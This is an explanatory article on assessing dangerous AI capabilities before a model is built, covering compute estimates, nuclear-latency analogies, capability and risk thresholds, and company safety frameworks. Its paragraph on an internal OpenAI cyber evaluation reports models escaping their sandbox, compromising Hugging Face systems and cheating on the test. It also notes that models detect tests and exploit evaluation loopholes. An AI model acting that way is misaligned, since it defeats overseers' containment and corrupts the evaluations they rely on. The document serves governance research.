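# Assessing Dangerous AI Capabilities Before a System Is Built

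## What can be assessed before a model exists

Assessing dangerous AI capabilities before a model is trained means judging what the model could do and who has the means to train it. Developers and governments need these judgements to decide when to add safeguards and when to stop a project. Dangerous capabilities include helping an untrained person make a biological weapon, breaking into computer networks without human direction, and doing research that leads to more capable AI systems.

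Carter Musheno of the Center for Strategic and International Studies argues in *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* (2026) that a capability becomes dangerous when it weakens a constraint on a credible path to harm. How much it weakens the constraint depends on what the actor already has. A model that explains uranium enrichment may help a state that owns centrifuges, but an ordinary user would still have none. Assessors therefore have to examine actors as well as models, and before a model exists they can examine only the actors.

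### How developers make a large model

A general-purpose AI model is a neural network, a very large set of numbers called weights or parameters that turn an input such as a question into an output such as an answer. During training, a program sets these numbers by feeding examples to the network and adjusting the weights slightly to reduce its errors. Because the model's abilities come from this process, its developers cannot determine them from the design.

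The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) divides model development into stages. Developers first collect and clean data, much of it from the internet. In the next stage, pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next piece of text in a very large body of text. For a leading model, this takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of GPUs, chips that perform many calculations at once. The resulting base model has absorbed a great deal of information but is not yet a useful assistant.

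Post-training covers all the training after pre-training. In fine-tuning, developers train the model on a smaller, chosen dataset, such as a collection of radiological images. In reinforcement learning, they reward good outputs and penalise bad ones. They then build the model into a system with filters, web access and other tools, including "scaffolding", which is software that lets the model plan and act over many steps.

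A company can use the system internally or offer it to outsiders. It can give outsiders access through a website or programming interface while keeping the weights, or it can publish the weights, making the model open-weight. Anyone with suitable hardware can then run and fine-tune it.

Bengio and colleagues report that building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, and that since January 2025 improvements have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computing when the model is used. This makes early assessment harder, because part of a model's ability now comes after initial training, the stage that outsiders can most easily foresee.

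### Training compute

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model. The unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation. (FLOP per second measures the speed of a chip, and writers often confuse the two.) For most language models a short formula gives a good approximation:

C = 6ND

Here C is the training compute, N the number of parameters and D the number of tokens, the short pieces of text on which the model trains. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Processing the token takes about two, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to correct the parameter afterwards takes about four more.

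The European Commission's (2025) guidelines for general-purpose AI models include an annex on estimating training compute. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* reproduces one of the Commission's examples, a language model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion tokens of training data. The approximate formula gives 6 × 3.8 billion × 3.3 trillion, or about 7.5 × 10²² FLOP, which matches the Commission's figure. Many recent models use only a fraction of their parameters for any one token, and for these the parameter count, N, should include only that fraction.

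The Joint Research Centre's *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models* also describes a hardware method for estimating training compute, which multiplies the number of chips by the time they run and the speed they actually reach. Another of the Commission's examples is a model that took 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP and 370,000 chip-hours on H100s, a data-centre chip made by Nvidia, or roughly 4.9 × 10¹⁴ operations per chip per second. Before training, N and D exist only in the developer's plans, so an outsider who wants to estimate a future training run will usually have to start from the chips, which are physical objects with invoices and electricity bills.

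### Latent capability and the nuclear comparison

An actor's latent capability is what a group or state has not built but could build with the chips, money, skill and published methods within its reach. Assessors estimate it by counting chips and engineers. The term can also apply to an existing model, where it means what the model does not do now but could do after fine-tuning or with better tools or prompts. Assessing that involves working with the model's weights to try to elicit more capability.

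Access to existing models can also expand what an actor could build. Bengio and colleagues describe distillation, in which a developer trains a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher". Some researchers have fine-tuned highly capable models this way with as few as 1,000 examples. A group with modest hardware can benefit from a training run that someone else paid for.

Scholars of nuclear weapons have studied latent actors, those that could build a weapon but have not, for decades. The political scientist Scott Sagan, in *Nuclear Latency and Nuclear Proliferation*, asked how quickly governments with different levels of expertise and technology could develop a weapon if they chose to. Fuhrmann and Tkach (2015), in *Almost nuclear*, counted 31 countries that gained the capacity to build a bomb between 1939 and 2012, of which only 10 acquired arsenals. Argentina, Brazil, Germany,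 the Netherlands and Japan all enrich uranium without intending to build weapons, according to *Nuclear Latency is Not Nuclear Proliferation* (2026), a commentary from RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore.

In both AI and nuclear assessment, capacity and intent require different evidence, and capacity can be expressed as the time an actor would need. Nuclear analysts speak of "breakout time", which RSIS defines as the time a country would need to produce 25 kg of uranium-235 at 90 per cent purity, given its declared stockpile and its enrichment plants. The 2015 agreement with Iran aimed to keep breakout time at one year, to leave time for diplomacy. The nearest equivalent in AI is catch-up time, the time an actor needs to reach a capability that a leading developer already has. Both technologies also depend on a scarce physical input. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance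 Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons from the nuclear case, several of which treat advanced chips as the input to track and control, much as non-proliferation policy treats fissile material.

The analogy with nuclear weapons fails where software differs from physical material. A thief who copies a model's weights can make as many more copies as he likes, which he could not do with a stolen bomb. Hatz notes that the release of trained weights has no direct nuclear parallel and that chips, which emit no radiation, are harder to detect than uranium. Know-how also spreads because researchers publish many of their training methods. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (2025) points out that fission requires rare materials and complex plants, whereas a model costs little to spread once its weights or the know-how are out.

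The missing yardstick seems to me-free readers of both literatures the more awkward gap for an assessor.

 

[Correction: the sentence above is garbled and should read: "For an assessor, the more awkward gap is the lack of a fixed yardstick."]

Physics determines how much enriched uranium a bomb needs, and that amount does not change. Nobody knows how much compute a dangerous model needs, and better methods keep lowering the amount. The nuclear record of restraint also does not carry over easily to AI. Two thirds of the states capable of building a nuclear arsenal stopped short of one, but an AI developer that holds back a more capable model gives up a commercial product, which those states did not have to do.

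### Compute, capability and risk thresholds

A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which specified duties apply. A capability threshold is a stated ability that requires specified safeguards or a halt once a model has it. A risk threshold is a stated limit on the probability and severity of harm that a developer or a society will accept.

People ultimately care about risk, which is the hardest of these to measure. Song, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *The Singapore Consensus*, a statement of research priorities in AI safety, observe that risk thresholds are often measurable indicators, such as the results of model evaluations. Test results then serve as a proxy for risk. Before a model exists, compute has to serve as a proxy for test results, and each substitution adds error. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature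 Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose monitoring training runs above 10²² FLOP and prohibiting those above 10²⁴. They concede that nobody knows what scale of training would produce particularly dangerous abilities, so they set the limits low.

### When an assessment can take place

A model's life has four natural points for an assessment. At each later point, assessors have more evidence about the model, but a halt can prevent less.

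| Moment | What assessors can know | What remains open | What a halt still prevents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | Chips, money, staff and published methods; the planned N and D, if the developer shares them; results from smaller models | What the model will be able to do | The model's existence |
| During training | Compute spent so far; the model's error in predicting text; test results on saved intermediate versions | What the rest of training and post-training will add | The finished model, though intermediate versions exist |
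| Before internal use | Test results on the finished model | Whether the tests drew out its best performance; how it behaves outside them | Use by the developer's own staff and systems |
| Before release | All of the above, with experience from internal use and findings of outside testers | What users will add with fine-tuning and tools | Public access |

In the first row, an assessor can say a good deal about means but much less about the outcome. A developer may know more than an outsider because it can train small versions of its design and extrapolate. The later rows also have weaknesses. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so a dangerous capability could go undetected even in a finished model.

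### Why waiting for the finished model may be too late

Training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs, but running it may take only a few. The trained model is also a file that can be stolen. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), a study of how governments could lose the option of restraining AI development, estimates that the weights of the top open models take up around one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. A thief could therefore use a model they could never have trained, and authorities who want to contain it must watch far smaller clusters than they would have before it was trained.

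Deleting a model is not a reliable way to undo its training, because copies exist in many places before training ends. Developers train a large model as many simultaneous copies on different chips and save intermediate versions. Barnett calls verifiable deletion an unsolved problem. He argues that even with tamper-proof logs, someone might extract the weights from the hardware, and that this would be easier for the developer than for an outsider. This problem matters most between rival states, each of which wants proof that the other has kept no copy. A company that only wants to keep its own model out of circulation has an easier task, if its security is good enough.

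A model can also cause harm before its developer releases it. On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models in an internal cybersecurity evaluation had escaped their isolated environment, reached the internet and compromised systems at Hugging Face, another AI company. According to CSIS's description of OpenAI's preliminary account, the models exploited a previously unknown vulnerability and obtained information that helped them cheat on the evaluation. Because the harm occurred during a capability test, an assessment timed for release would have come too late. This is a reason to estimate a model's abilities before deciding how securely to test it.

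Barnett and Scher, who both work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, call not only for early assessment but also for governments to be able to prevent the training of dangerous models altogether. A reader can accept their points about copying and deletion without accepting that policy. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma", in which acting too soon can entrench measures that do not work and waiting for conclusive data can leave society exposed. Tests on finished models have also proved useful. In 2025 several companies added safeguards to new models because testing before release could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. All this supports starting assessment before a model is built, with wide margins, and testing the model once it exists.

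### An invented actor

Suppose a group has 2,000 H100 chips for 90 days, or 4.32 million chip-hours. That is nearly twelve times what the Commission's H100 example used. Scher and colleagues put the price of 16 H100s at about $500,000 in 2025. At that rate, 2,000 would cost about $62 million to buy, though the group might rent them. The cluster would be at most a fifth the size of those that train leading models.

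The hardware still allows a training run of several times 10²⁴ FLOP if the chips run at ordinary efficiency. Scher and colleagues estimate that training took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP for DeepSeek-R1 and 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP for gpt-oss-120B, two open-weight models released in 2025. The group has competent engineers who read the published research, and it can download open-weight models. It has not yet trained its own model, and outsiders do not know what it intends to build.

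## Writing a capability threshold that can be tested

A capability threshold has to state precisely which ability counts as dangerous. Without that definition, nobody can say whether a group with 2,000 chips could build a dangerous model. "Dangerous in biology" is too vague, for example, because two competent testers could look at the same results and disagree about whether a model had met the threshold.

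### From a path to harm to a written threshold

Writing a threshold begins with describing a path to harm, which means a particular kind of actor, a target and the steps between them. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy for handling dangerous capabilities, sets five conditions that a path must meet before OpenAI tracks the capability closely. The path must be plausible, and the capability behind it must be measurable with tests. The harm must be severe, which OpenAI defines as thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Nobody could have caused the harm with the tools of 2021, and it must either happen at once or have no feasible remedy.

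Whoever writes a threshold then looks for the step at which AI would matter most. An amateur who wants to make a known biological weapon, for example, needs information, materials, laboratory skill and a way to release the weapon. If the information is already in libraries, a model that repeats it changes little, but if most amateurs fail in the laboratory, a model that can work out why an experiment went wrong may remove the obstacle that had protected everyone else. This applies Musheno's point about constraints to each step, and it explains why a high score in a biology exam is weak evidence of danger.

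The next part of the threshold describes the ability itself and names the person helped, the task and the comparison. OpenAI defines a novice as "anyone with a basic relevant technical background" and compares the model's help with unlimited use of the tools available in 2021. The fixed year matters because a company that compared its model with whatever else was on the market could find that each new model added very little, even though together they had added a great deal.

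Nobody can test this ability directly without letting novices make weapons, so testers need measurable signs of it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) calls such a sign a key risk indicator and pairs it with a key control indicator, which measures how well the safeguards work. If the risk indicator reaches its limit, the control indicator must also reach a set level. For the laboratory step, the risk indicator could be the share of troubleshooting questions that a model answers correctly, and the control indicator the share of harmful requests that its filters stop. Because the questions are easier than the real task, a model that fails them after testers have seriously tried to get its best performance probably cannot help a novice much, but passing does not show that it can.

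The last step is to set an alert level below the threshold, because models improve between tests and safeguards take time to build. Anthropic tried to quantify this margin with a sixfold "scaling buffer" in its first Responsible Scaling Policy, its equivalent of OpenAI's framework, in September 2023. It acknowledged in an October 2024 entry in its change log (Anthropic, 2026) that it had not explicitly designed its tests in one domain to establish that buffer, and that its methods could not predict such a margin with confidence. OpenAI instead uses a lower threshold as the warning. A model reaches "High" in self-improvement when its effect equals giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career research engineer as an assistant. By then, OpenAI expects to have made significant progress on the security it would need at the next level.

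Outsiders watching the group with 2,000 chips cannot run any of these tests because the group has no model yet. They can still use the written threshold to forecast whether the group could use its cluster, published methods and existing open-weight models to produce a model that guides a novice through the laboratory step. If the group might publish the weights, the outsiders should also ignore any filters, because users could remove them.

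### Risk thresholds and where to draw the line

These steps produce a threshold but do not settle how high it should be. That should depend on how much harm people will accept, which regulators in some older industries state as a number. In US aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. The British nuclear regulator considers the risk of death to a member of the public unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant-year and broadly acceptable below one in a million.

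In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) take these examples as a model for AI companies. A company that states its limit in advance has less room to persuade itself that whatever risk it finds in a finished product is acceptable. It can also spend its safety budget consistently across different dangers. Because the limit specifies harm and not how to prevent it, the company avoids committing too early to safeguards that may turn out to be wrong.

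Koessler and colleagues do not want companies to decide on risk estimates alone, however. Estimating the risk from AI is extremely hard, and a general-purpose model has good uses as well as bad ones. A company that must keep its estimated risk below a limit also has a reason to produce low estimates. Setting the limit means weighing harms against benefits and deciding how much the cost of safeguards should count and what to do when all of these are uncertain. They consider regulators the most legitimate people to set it.

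"Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI" recommends that companies define risk thresholds, use them to help set capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on the capability thresholds when deciding whether to train or release a model. To set a capability threshold this way, a company builds a risk model, which maps the ways a capability could lead to harm. It then looks for the capability at which the estimated risk would exceed the risk threshold, and for the safeguards that would bring the risk back below it. US nuclear regulators use risk thresholds in a similar way to determine what safety measures are adequate.

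A risk estimate too unreliable to decide a release directly can still help set the capability threshold that decides it. Errors in the estimate carry over to the threshold, but a company can set the threshold months before a launch, when outsiders have time to criticise the reasoning, and can correct it with other considerations. Koessler and colleagues insist that the risk estimate should inform the threshold without determining it.

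### An example with invented numbers

Suppose that 100 people a year would like to carry out a biological attack and that 10% of them try. Each success kills 1,000 people. Society will tolerate one extra death a year from the release of a model. The calculation is then:

extra deaths per year = would-be attackers × share who try × rise in the chance of success × deaths per success

1 = 100 × 0.10 × rise × 1,000

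The permitted rise is 1 in 10,000, or 0.01 percentage points.

No trial with human subjects could detect such a small change. Suppose that 5% of novices succeed at the task without the model. A randomised trial with 100 people in each group would have an 80% chance of detecting a rise of about 12 percentage points, which in this example would mean 1,200 extra deaths a year. To have an 80% chance of detecting the permitted rise of 0.01 points, the trial would need about 75 million people in each group. Even if nobody succeeded without the model, about 30,000 people would have to try the task with it for a 95% chance of at least one success.

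Safeguards increase the permitted rise among those who get past them. If filters block the model's help in 99 of 100 attempts, that rise becomes 1 percentage point, which is still far too small for a trial of ordinary size to detect. Publishing the weights removes this allowance.

The formula also assumes that the model does not change how many people try. If it encouraged an eleventh person to try and the success rate stayed at 5%, expected deaths would rise by 50 a year. The inputs are also guesses. If the number of would-be attackers, the share who try and the deaths per success could each be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction, the permitted rise could be anywhere between 0.00001 and 10 percentage points.

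A company can set its capability threshold well below the point at which a model would clearly help, and use tests to show that the model falls short of that threshold by a wide margin. It cannot run a trial and compare the result with its risk threshold. For example, a trial that finds no difference between two groups of 100 does not show that the risk is tolerable.

### Modelling the risk of cyberattacks

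Cyberattacks provide better data than biological attacks because criminals attack computer networks every day. In 2025, Barrett and colleagues used this data to build nine probabilistic models of AI-assisted attacks. Each model covers one combination of attacker, target and method, with attackers ranging from hobbyists to states running their top-priority operations.

The calculation has the same form as the biological example. Expected annual damage is the frequency of attacks multiplied by the chance that an attack succeeds and by the damage per successful attack. The modellers split frequency into the number of attackers and the attempts each one makes, to tell whether AI brings in new attackers or leads existing ones to attack more often. They used MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue, to split the chance of success into the stages of an attack, such as getting into a network and moving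 through it. They first estimated every quantity for attackers without AI and had a cybersecurity expert review each value.

To estimate what AI adds, the researchers needed a measure of a model's ability. They picked two from more than 20 benchmarks: Cybench, a set of 40 hacking puzzles, and BountyBench, which uses real flaws that companies had paid rewards for. They then asked nine cybersecurity experts how likely a given attacker would be to complete a given stage with a model that could solve puzzles up to a certain difficulty. The experts answered twice, with a discussion in between.

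That question is the weakest part of the method. Critics object that benchmark scores are weak evidence about the steps of a real attack, and that an expert who knows a model well should not have to reason from its puzzle scores. The modellers largely agree. Some of their experts complained that the puzzle they were given was not really relevant to the stage they had to estimate, and the modellers call the reliance on two benchmarks probably their main limitation. They plan to add more realistic tests on simulated networks and records of actual incidents.

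The critics and the modellers disagree more deeply about whether to break the problem into pieces at all. The critics would show experts the model and ask them directly how much damage to expect in a year. The modellers reply that experts find narrow questions easier, and that each expert may imagine a different scenario when asked a broad one. Breaking the problem into pieces also shows where the risk comes from, which a single number does not. The critics answer that experts who agree on every narrow question may still disagree about the total, and that the modellers' assumptions then hide this disagreement.

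The models make strong assumptions. They treat all their quantities as independent, but if attacks became very profitable, more people would attempt them, and defenders who lost enough money would spend more on defence. Small errors also multiply. If experts overestimate the chance of success at each of five stages by a fifth, their estimate of the overall chance will be about two and a half times the correct value.

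For someone writing a capability threshold, the parts of a risk estimate are probably more useful than the total. They can show which stage of an attack holds criminals back, and therefore which ability the threshold should name. Nuclear safety gives some support for this. In 1975 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published WASH-1400, the first systematic use of probabilities in reactor safety. The Commission partly rejected its findings in 1979, but the study had identified seemingly minor events as major contributors to accident risk, and the Three Mile Island accident that year developed from such events.

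### How the companies define their levels

OpenAI sets two thresholds in each area it tracks. A model reaches "High" if it significantly increases the risk of severe harm by an existing route, and "Critical" if it opens a new route without precedent. A model at High needs safeguards before release and appropriate security during development. A model at Critical also needs safeguards during development, and OpenAI is to halt further development until it has specified which safeguards would suffice. This wording comes from the Preparedness Framework of April 2025. In May 2026 OpenAI published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to meet new legal duties, and described the Preparedness Framework as still the foundation of its approach (OpenAI, 2026).

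Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 and CB-2. *CB Threat Models*, a summary of the document that Anthropic published with its model Claude Mythos Preview, gives the wording of CB-1. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* records the definition of CB-2 that Anthropic adopted in May 2026.

| Level | Who gains | What becomes possible |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | A novice with a basic relevant technical background | Creating a known biological or chemical threat |
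| OpenAI, Critical | An expert, or the model working alone with tools and equipment | For the expert, developing a highly dangerous new threat; for the model alone, the full engineering or synthesis of a biological threat |
| Anthropic, CB-1 | People with basic technical backgrounds, such as a first degree in science | Making or obtaining, and then deploying, weapons that could cause catastrophic damage |
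| Anthropic, CB-2 | People who would otherwise need a world-leading specialist | Developing a new chemical or biological weapon from start to finish |

The two companies' thresholds are similar, but the differences could matter to a tester. OpenAI's High covers only creating the threat, whereas Anthropic's CB-1 also includes deploying the weapon, so a model that helped only in the laboratory could meet OpenAI's definition and arguably miss Anthropic's. Both companies leave the amount of help required to judgement. OpenAI writes of "meaningful" assistance and Anthropic of the ability to "significantly help", but neither gives a number that a trial could confirm or refute.

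Google DeepMind calls its thresholds critical capability levels. At these levels, a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm if the company did nothing to reduce that risk, so they are the same kind of threshold as High or CB-1.

In cybersecurity, a model reaches OpenAI's High level if it automates whole operations against "reasonably hardened" targets, or automates the discovery and exploitation of useful vulnerabilities. To reach Critical, it must find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack from a general instruction. The commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* calls the High level vague and objects to the word "automating", since a model could make human attackers far more effective long before it replaced them. The objection is a good one, because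 in the cyber models above, such an AI would raise both the number of attempts and the chance of success without meeting the definition.

The thresholds for AI research contain numbers, but these are speeds of progress, which a tester cannot measure in a single model. OpenAI's Critical level requires either an AI research scientist of superhuman ability or an improvement from one generation of models to the next in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. Anthropic's equivalent is a doubling of the pace of progress, which it has described as compressing two years of progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one. OpenAI calls the fivefold speed-up a lagging indicator, because the acceleration will have gone on for months before anyone can confirm it. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic instead used its expectations of future models to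 determine, in November 2026, that it had met its threshold.

### How the frameworks scored

OpenAI, Anthropic and ten other companies published frameworks of this kind after a summit in Seoul in 2024, where companies promised to set thresholds for intolerable risk. In December 2025, Stelling and colleagues at the non-profit SaferAI graded all twelve against 65 weighted criteria adapted from aviation, nuclear power and other high-risk industries. The median score was 18%, with Anthropic highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%.

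The criteria fall into four groups. In the table, the "best available" score is what a company would get if it adopted, on each criterion, the strongest practice any of the twelve had.

| Group | What the criteria cover | Best available | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | Known and unknown risks, and how each could lead to harm | 47% | 16% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | The risk a company will accept, and the indicators that stand for it | 39% | 17% |
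| Risk treatment | Security, safeguards and continued monitoring | 54% | 21% |
| Risk governance | Who decides, who checks and what becomes public | 75% | 20% |

The best available score in the analysis group, which matters most for writing thresholds, is only 39%. Every company scored below 25% on defining the risk it would tolerate, usually because it relied on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable conditions. Koessler and colleagues had asked companies to define tolerable risk first. Most companies also scored near zero on looking for dangers outside the familiar categories, so a model could become dangerous in a way that no threshold covers.

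The grades measure written commitments, and a company may do more or less in practice than it promises. The graders checked whether each commitment was present, not how good it was. They also took their ideal from a framework proposed by SaferAI's Siméon Campos and others, and a different ideal would have produced different percentages. The comparison between companies is therefore more reliable than the scores. A company that adopted the best practice among its peers on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median, so the low scores are not simply the result of impossible standards.

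Stelling and colleagues also found that companies kept discretion where a threshold should bind them. Most wrote that they "may consider" pausing, or would act "as appropriate". Several judged their own risk relative to that of their competitors, and if every company does this, standards can fall across the industry.

### When a company rewrites its own threshold

The most common complaint about these thresholds is that the company that writes them can also change them. The main example is Anthropic, which rewrote its policy in February 2026.

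Under version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from May 2025, the company could deploy a model if its capabilities were far enough from the thresholds or if Anthropic had put the required safeguards in place. On February 10, 2026, two weeks before it replaced the policy, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold for AI research. It added that confidently ruling out a crossing was becoming harder and required assessments that were "more subjective than we would like".

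Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is a complete rewrite. Anthropic now publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap, which lists its safety goals, and Risk Reports, which quantify the risk from all the models it has deployed. An appendix covers commitments that depend on competitors. Semafor reported at the time, in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, that the company would no longer pause for lack of safeguards if it did not have a significant lead over a rival. In April 2026 Anthropic clarified that it could still pause whenever it saw fit, as it could have done without any policy.

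Anthropic explained the rewrite by pointing to how much its models had changed. In September 2023 they were essentially chat programs, and by 2026 they could browse the web, run code, operate computers and act on their own over many steps. Each new ability had brought new risks, and the company expected that to continue. A list of thresholds written for chat programs would have had gaps. The difficulty Anthropic had reported on February 10 is also real, because a threshold gives poor guidance on when to stop if nobody can confidently rule out that a model has crossed it.

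Neither reason quite explains making a pause depend on competitors. A company could respond to gaps by adding thresholds, and to ambiguity by wording a threshold more clearly or widening its margin. The argument for the condition is that if a careful company stops alone, less careful ones may take the lead and the world may be no safer. That could be true, but it makes the commitment weakest in a close race, when the pressure to cut corners is greatest. The Risk Reports do give outsiders more to examine than a statement of whether a model has crossed a line. But they also make Anthropic's decisions depend more on estimates of risk, which Koessler and colleagues thought too unreliable for that role.

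One way to judge a revision is to check whether a model that would have met the old wording would also meet the new. In April 2026 Anthropic specified that doubling the rate of progress meant overall progress in AI capabilities, not researchers' productivity. This settled an ambiguity, but Anthropic chose the reading that is harder to meet, because researchers could become twice as productive without progress doubling. The May change to CB-2, which Anthropic calls a clarification, is more doubtful. The old wording concerned help to "moderately resourced expert-backed teams", while the new wording requires a model to stand in for a world-leading specialist. A model could help a competent team a great deal without replacing such a specialist, so the new threshold appears to be higher.

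Anthropic and OpenAI have both continued to revise their frameworks. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on July 8. By November, the company was considering another update to preserve human control over the development of its models, according to UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*. OpenAI dropped its Low and Medium levels in 2025 and moved persuasion out of its framework. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that the company was rewriting the whole document after concluding that a forthcoming model might have reached the Critical level in cybersecurity.

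Some of these changes reflect ordinary learning, and a company that never revised its thresholds would be stuck with its early mistakes. Stelling and colleagues ask companies to keep a log of changes with a justification for each, so that outsiders can distinguish corrections from lowered standards. Anthropic keeps such a log, and the comparisons above would have been much harder to make without it. Lowering standards unnoticed would be even harder for a company that had stated its risk tolerance as a number.

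The law gives limited help. California's SB-53 requires large developers to publish their frameworks and allows fines of up to $1 million each time a developer violates its own. But what counts as a violation remains unclear, and a company that fears a fine has a reason to promise less or use vaguer wording.

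## Estimating how much computing power an actor can use

Once a threshold has been defined by an ability, an assessor has to judge whether a particular group could train a model that has it. The natural place to start is the group's computing power. According to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), the compute used to train the most notable AI models has grown 4.1-fold a year since 2010, mainly because developers used larger clusters of chips. A group with few chips cannot train such a model from scratch, however good its engineers are.

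### The formula, and a check on GPT-4

In full, the hardware method for estimating training compute multiplies four numbers:

training compute = chips × peak operations per second × utilisation × seconds

The peak is the speed on the manufacturer's data sheet. Utilisation is the share of that speed the chips reach in practice. It is below 100% because chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from each other. According to Epoch AI's *Estimation*, a methods page from a research organisation that tracks AI hardware, large training runs typically reach 30–50%. The H100 example in the European Commission's guidelines works out at about 49%.

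OpenAI has not disclosed how much compute it used to train GPT-4, released in March 2023. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* cites leaked data suggesting that OpenAI trained it on around 25,000 A100 chips for 90 to 100 days. An A100 can perform at most 312 × 10¹² floating-point operations (FLOP) per second, so at full speed the cluster would have performed about 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 95 days. A common estimate of the compute OpenAI actually used is 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which implies a utilisation of about 31%.

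That figure is believable, but it is a weak test of the formula. Epoch AI bases its own estimate for GPT-4 on secondhand reports of the hardware and the duration, so the total and the inputs are not independent evidence. It classes this estimate as "speculative", meaning it could be up to 31 times too high or too low. The check would still have revealed a very large error. An implied utilisation of 3% or 150% would have meant that at least one of the reported numbers was wrong.

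### The invented actor's training run

The group with 2,000 H100s has a peak of 989 × 10¹² operations per second on each chip. At 40% utilisation for 90 days, or 7.78 million seconds, the result is:

2,000 × 989 × 10¹² × 0.40 × 7.78 million ≈ 6.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP

This is nearly a third of the estimate for GPT-4, and more than Scher and colleagues estimate for either DeepSeek-R1 or gpt-oss-120B. The cluster would take about 15 days to pass 10²⁴ FLOP, the level above which they would prohibit training, and 146 days to reach 10²⁵ FLOP, a threshold in European law.

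An outsider would not know any of the inputs exactly. The table changes one at a time and keeps the others fixed.

| Input | Range | Training compute, in 10²⁴ FLOP | High divided by low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | 1,000 to 4,000 | 3.1 to 12.3 | 4.0 |
| Duration | 60 to 165 days | 4.1 to 11.3 | 2.8 |
| Number format | 16-bit or 8-bit | 6.2 or 12.3 | 2.0 |
| Utilisation | 30% to 50% | 4.6 to 7.7 | 1.7 |

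The total would be 1.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP if every input were at its low end and 5.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP if every input were at its high end, a nearly fortyfold difference. The errors are unlikely to all fall in the same direction.

Doubling any input doubles the estimate, so the most important input is the one outsiders know least about, usually the number of chips. Utilisation is known from experience to fall within a narrow range, and few developers will wait a year for a run to finish, but only money and supply limit how many chips a group can have. If a group had 10,000 chips and outsiders had found only 2,000, their estimate would be five times too low.

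Using the wrong number format is an easier mistake to avoid. Chips work faster when they store each number in fewer bits, and an H100 is twice as fast with 8 bits as with 16. Epoch AI's *Methodology* says that, to Epoch's knowledge, most frontier training runs now use 8-bit numbers. Nvidia's data sheets also usually quote speeds "with sparsity", a shortcut that doubles the figure and does not apply to most training. Someone who used the data sheet's 8-bit figure with sparsity would estimate 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP for the group, four times the 16-bit answer.

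### Sales and ownership

The broadest evidence about chips comes from the companies that sell them. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* draws on earnings statements, analysts' estimates and press reports, and *AI Chip Owners* then divides the chips among their buyers. To add up different types of chip, Epoch AI converts each to "H100-equivalents" by comparing peak 8-bit speeds. A million of Google's TPUv7 chips, for example, count as about 2.3 million H100s. The dates are approximate because a seller records revenue when it delivers to its immediate customer, which may be a company that only assembles servers. The final owner may need weeks or months more to get the chips running.

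Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle own over 70% of the world's AI compute. Google alone owns roughly a quarter of the total, equivalent to about 5 million H100s. Chinese companies owned just over 5% at the end of 2025, not counting smuggled chips. Epoch AI's *AI chips* also reports an estimate that 72% of AI compute since 2022 went to the United States and about 10% to China, including Chinese-made chips.

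These totals show which companies and countries could train a leading model, but they are no use for finding a small actor. Google's share implies a world total of around 20 million H100-equivalents, and the invented group's 2,000 chips are one ten-thousandth of that. In April 2026, Epoch AI corrected a total that it had overstated by around a million H100-equivalents because it had not subtracted Oracle's chips properly, according to its *Changelog*. The error was about 5% of the world total, but 500 times the size of the group's cluster.

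### Electricity and satellite images

Chips also need electricity. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, the rest of the server multiplies that by 1.82, and cooling and other losses in an efficient building add another 8%. These factors, which Epoch AI uses for training hardware, give the group a peak draw of about 2.8 megawatts (MW), roughly what 2,200 American homes use. With the higher overheads that Epoch AI assumes for data centres outside the largest companies, the peak draw is about 4 MW, which is as much as many factories use.

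Epoch AI puts the average power consumption of the data centres it covers at 60–80% of capacity, because of idle time and maintenance. An analyst who treated metered average consumption as the peak would therefore undercount the chips.

At large sites, analysts can estimate power from satellite images. They identify a data centre by its cooling units, rows of backup generators and electrical substation. They then count and measure the cooling fans, and use the specifications of hundreds of commercial products to work out how much heat the equipment can remove. That gives the power available to the computing hardware, or IT power. They divide this by the power each chip needs to estimate the number of chips. Epoch AI expects 80% of its IT power estimates to fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

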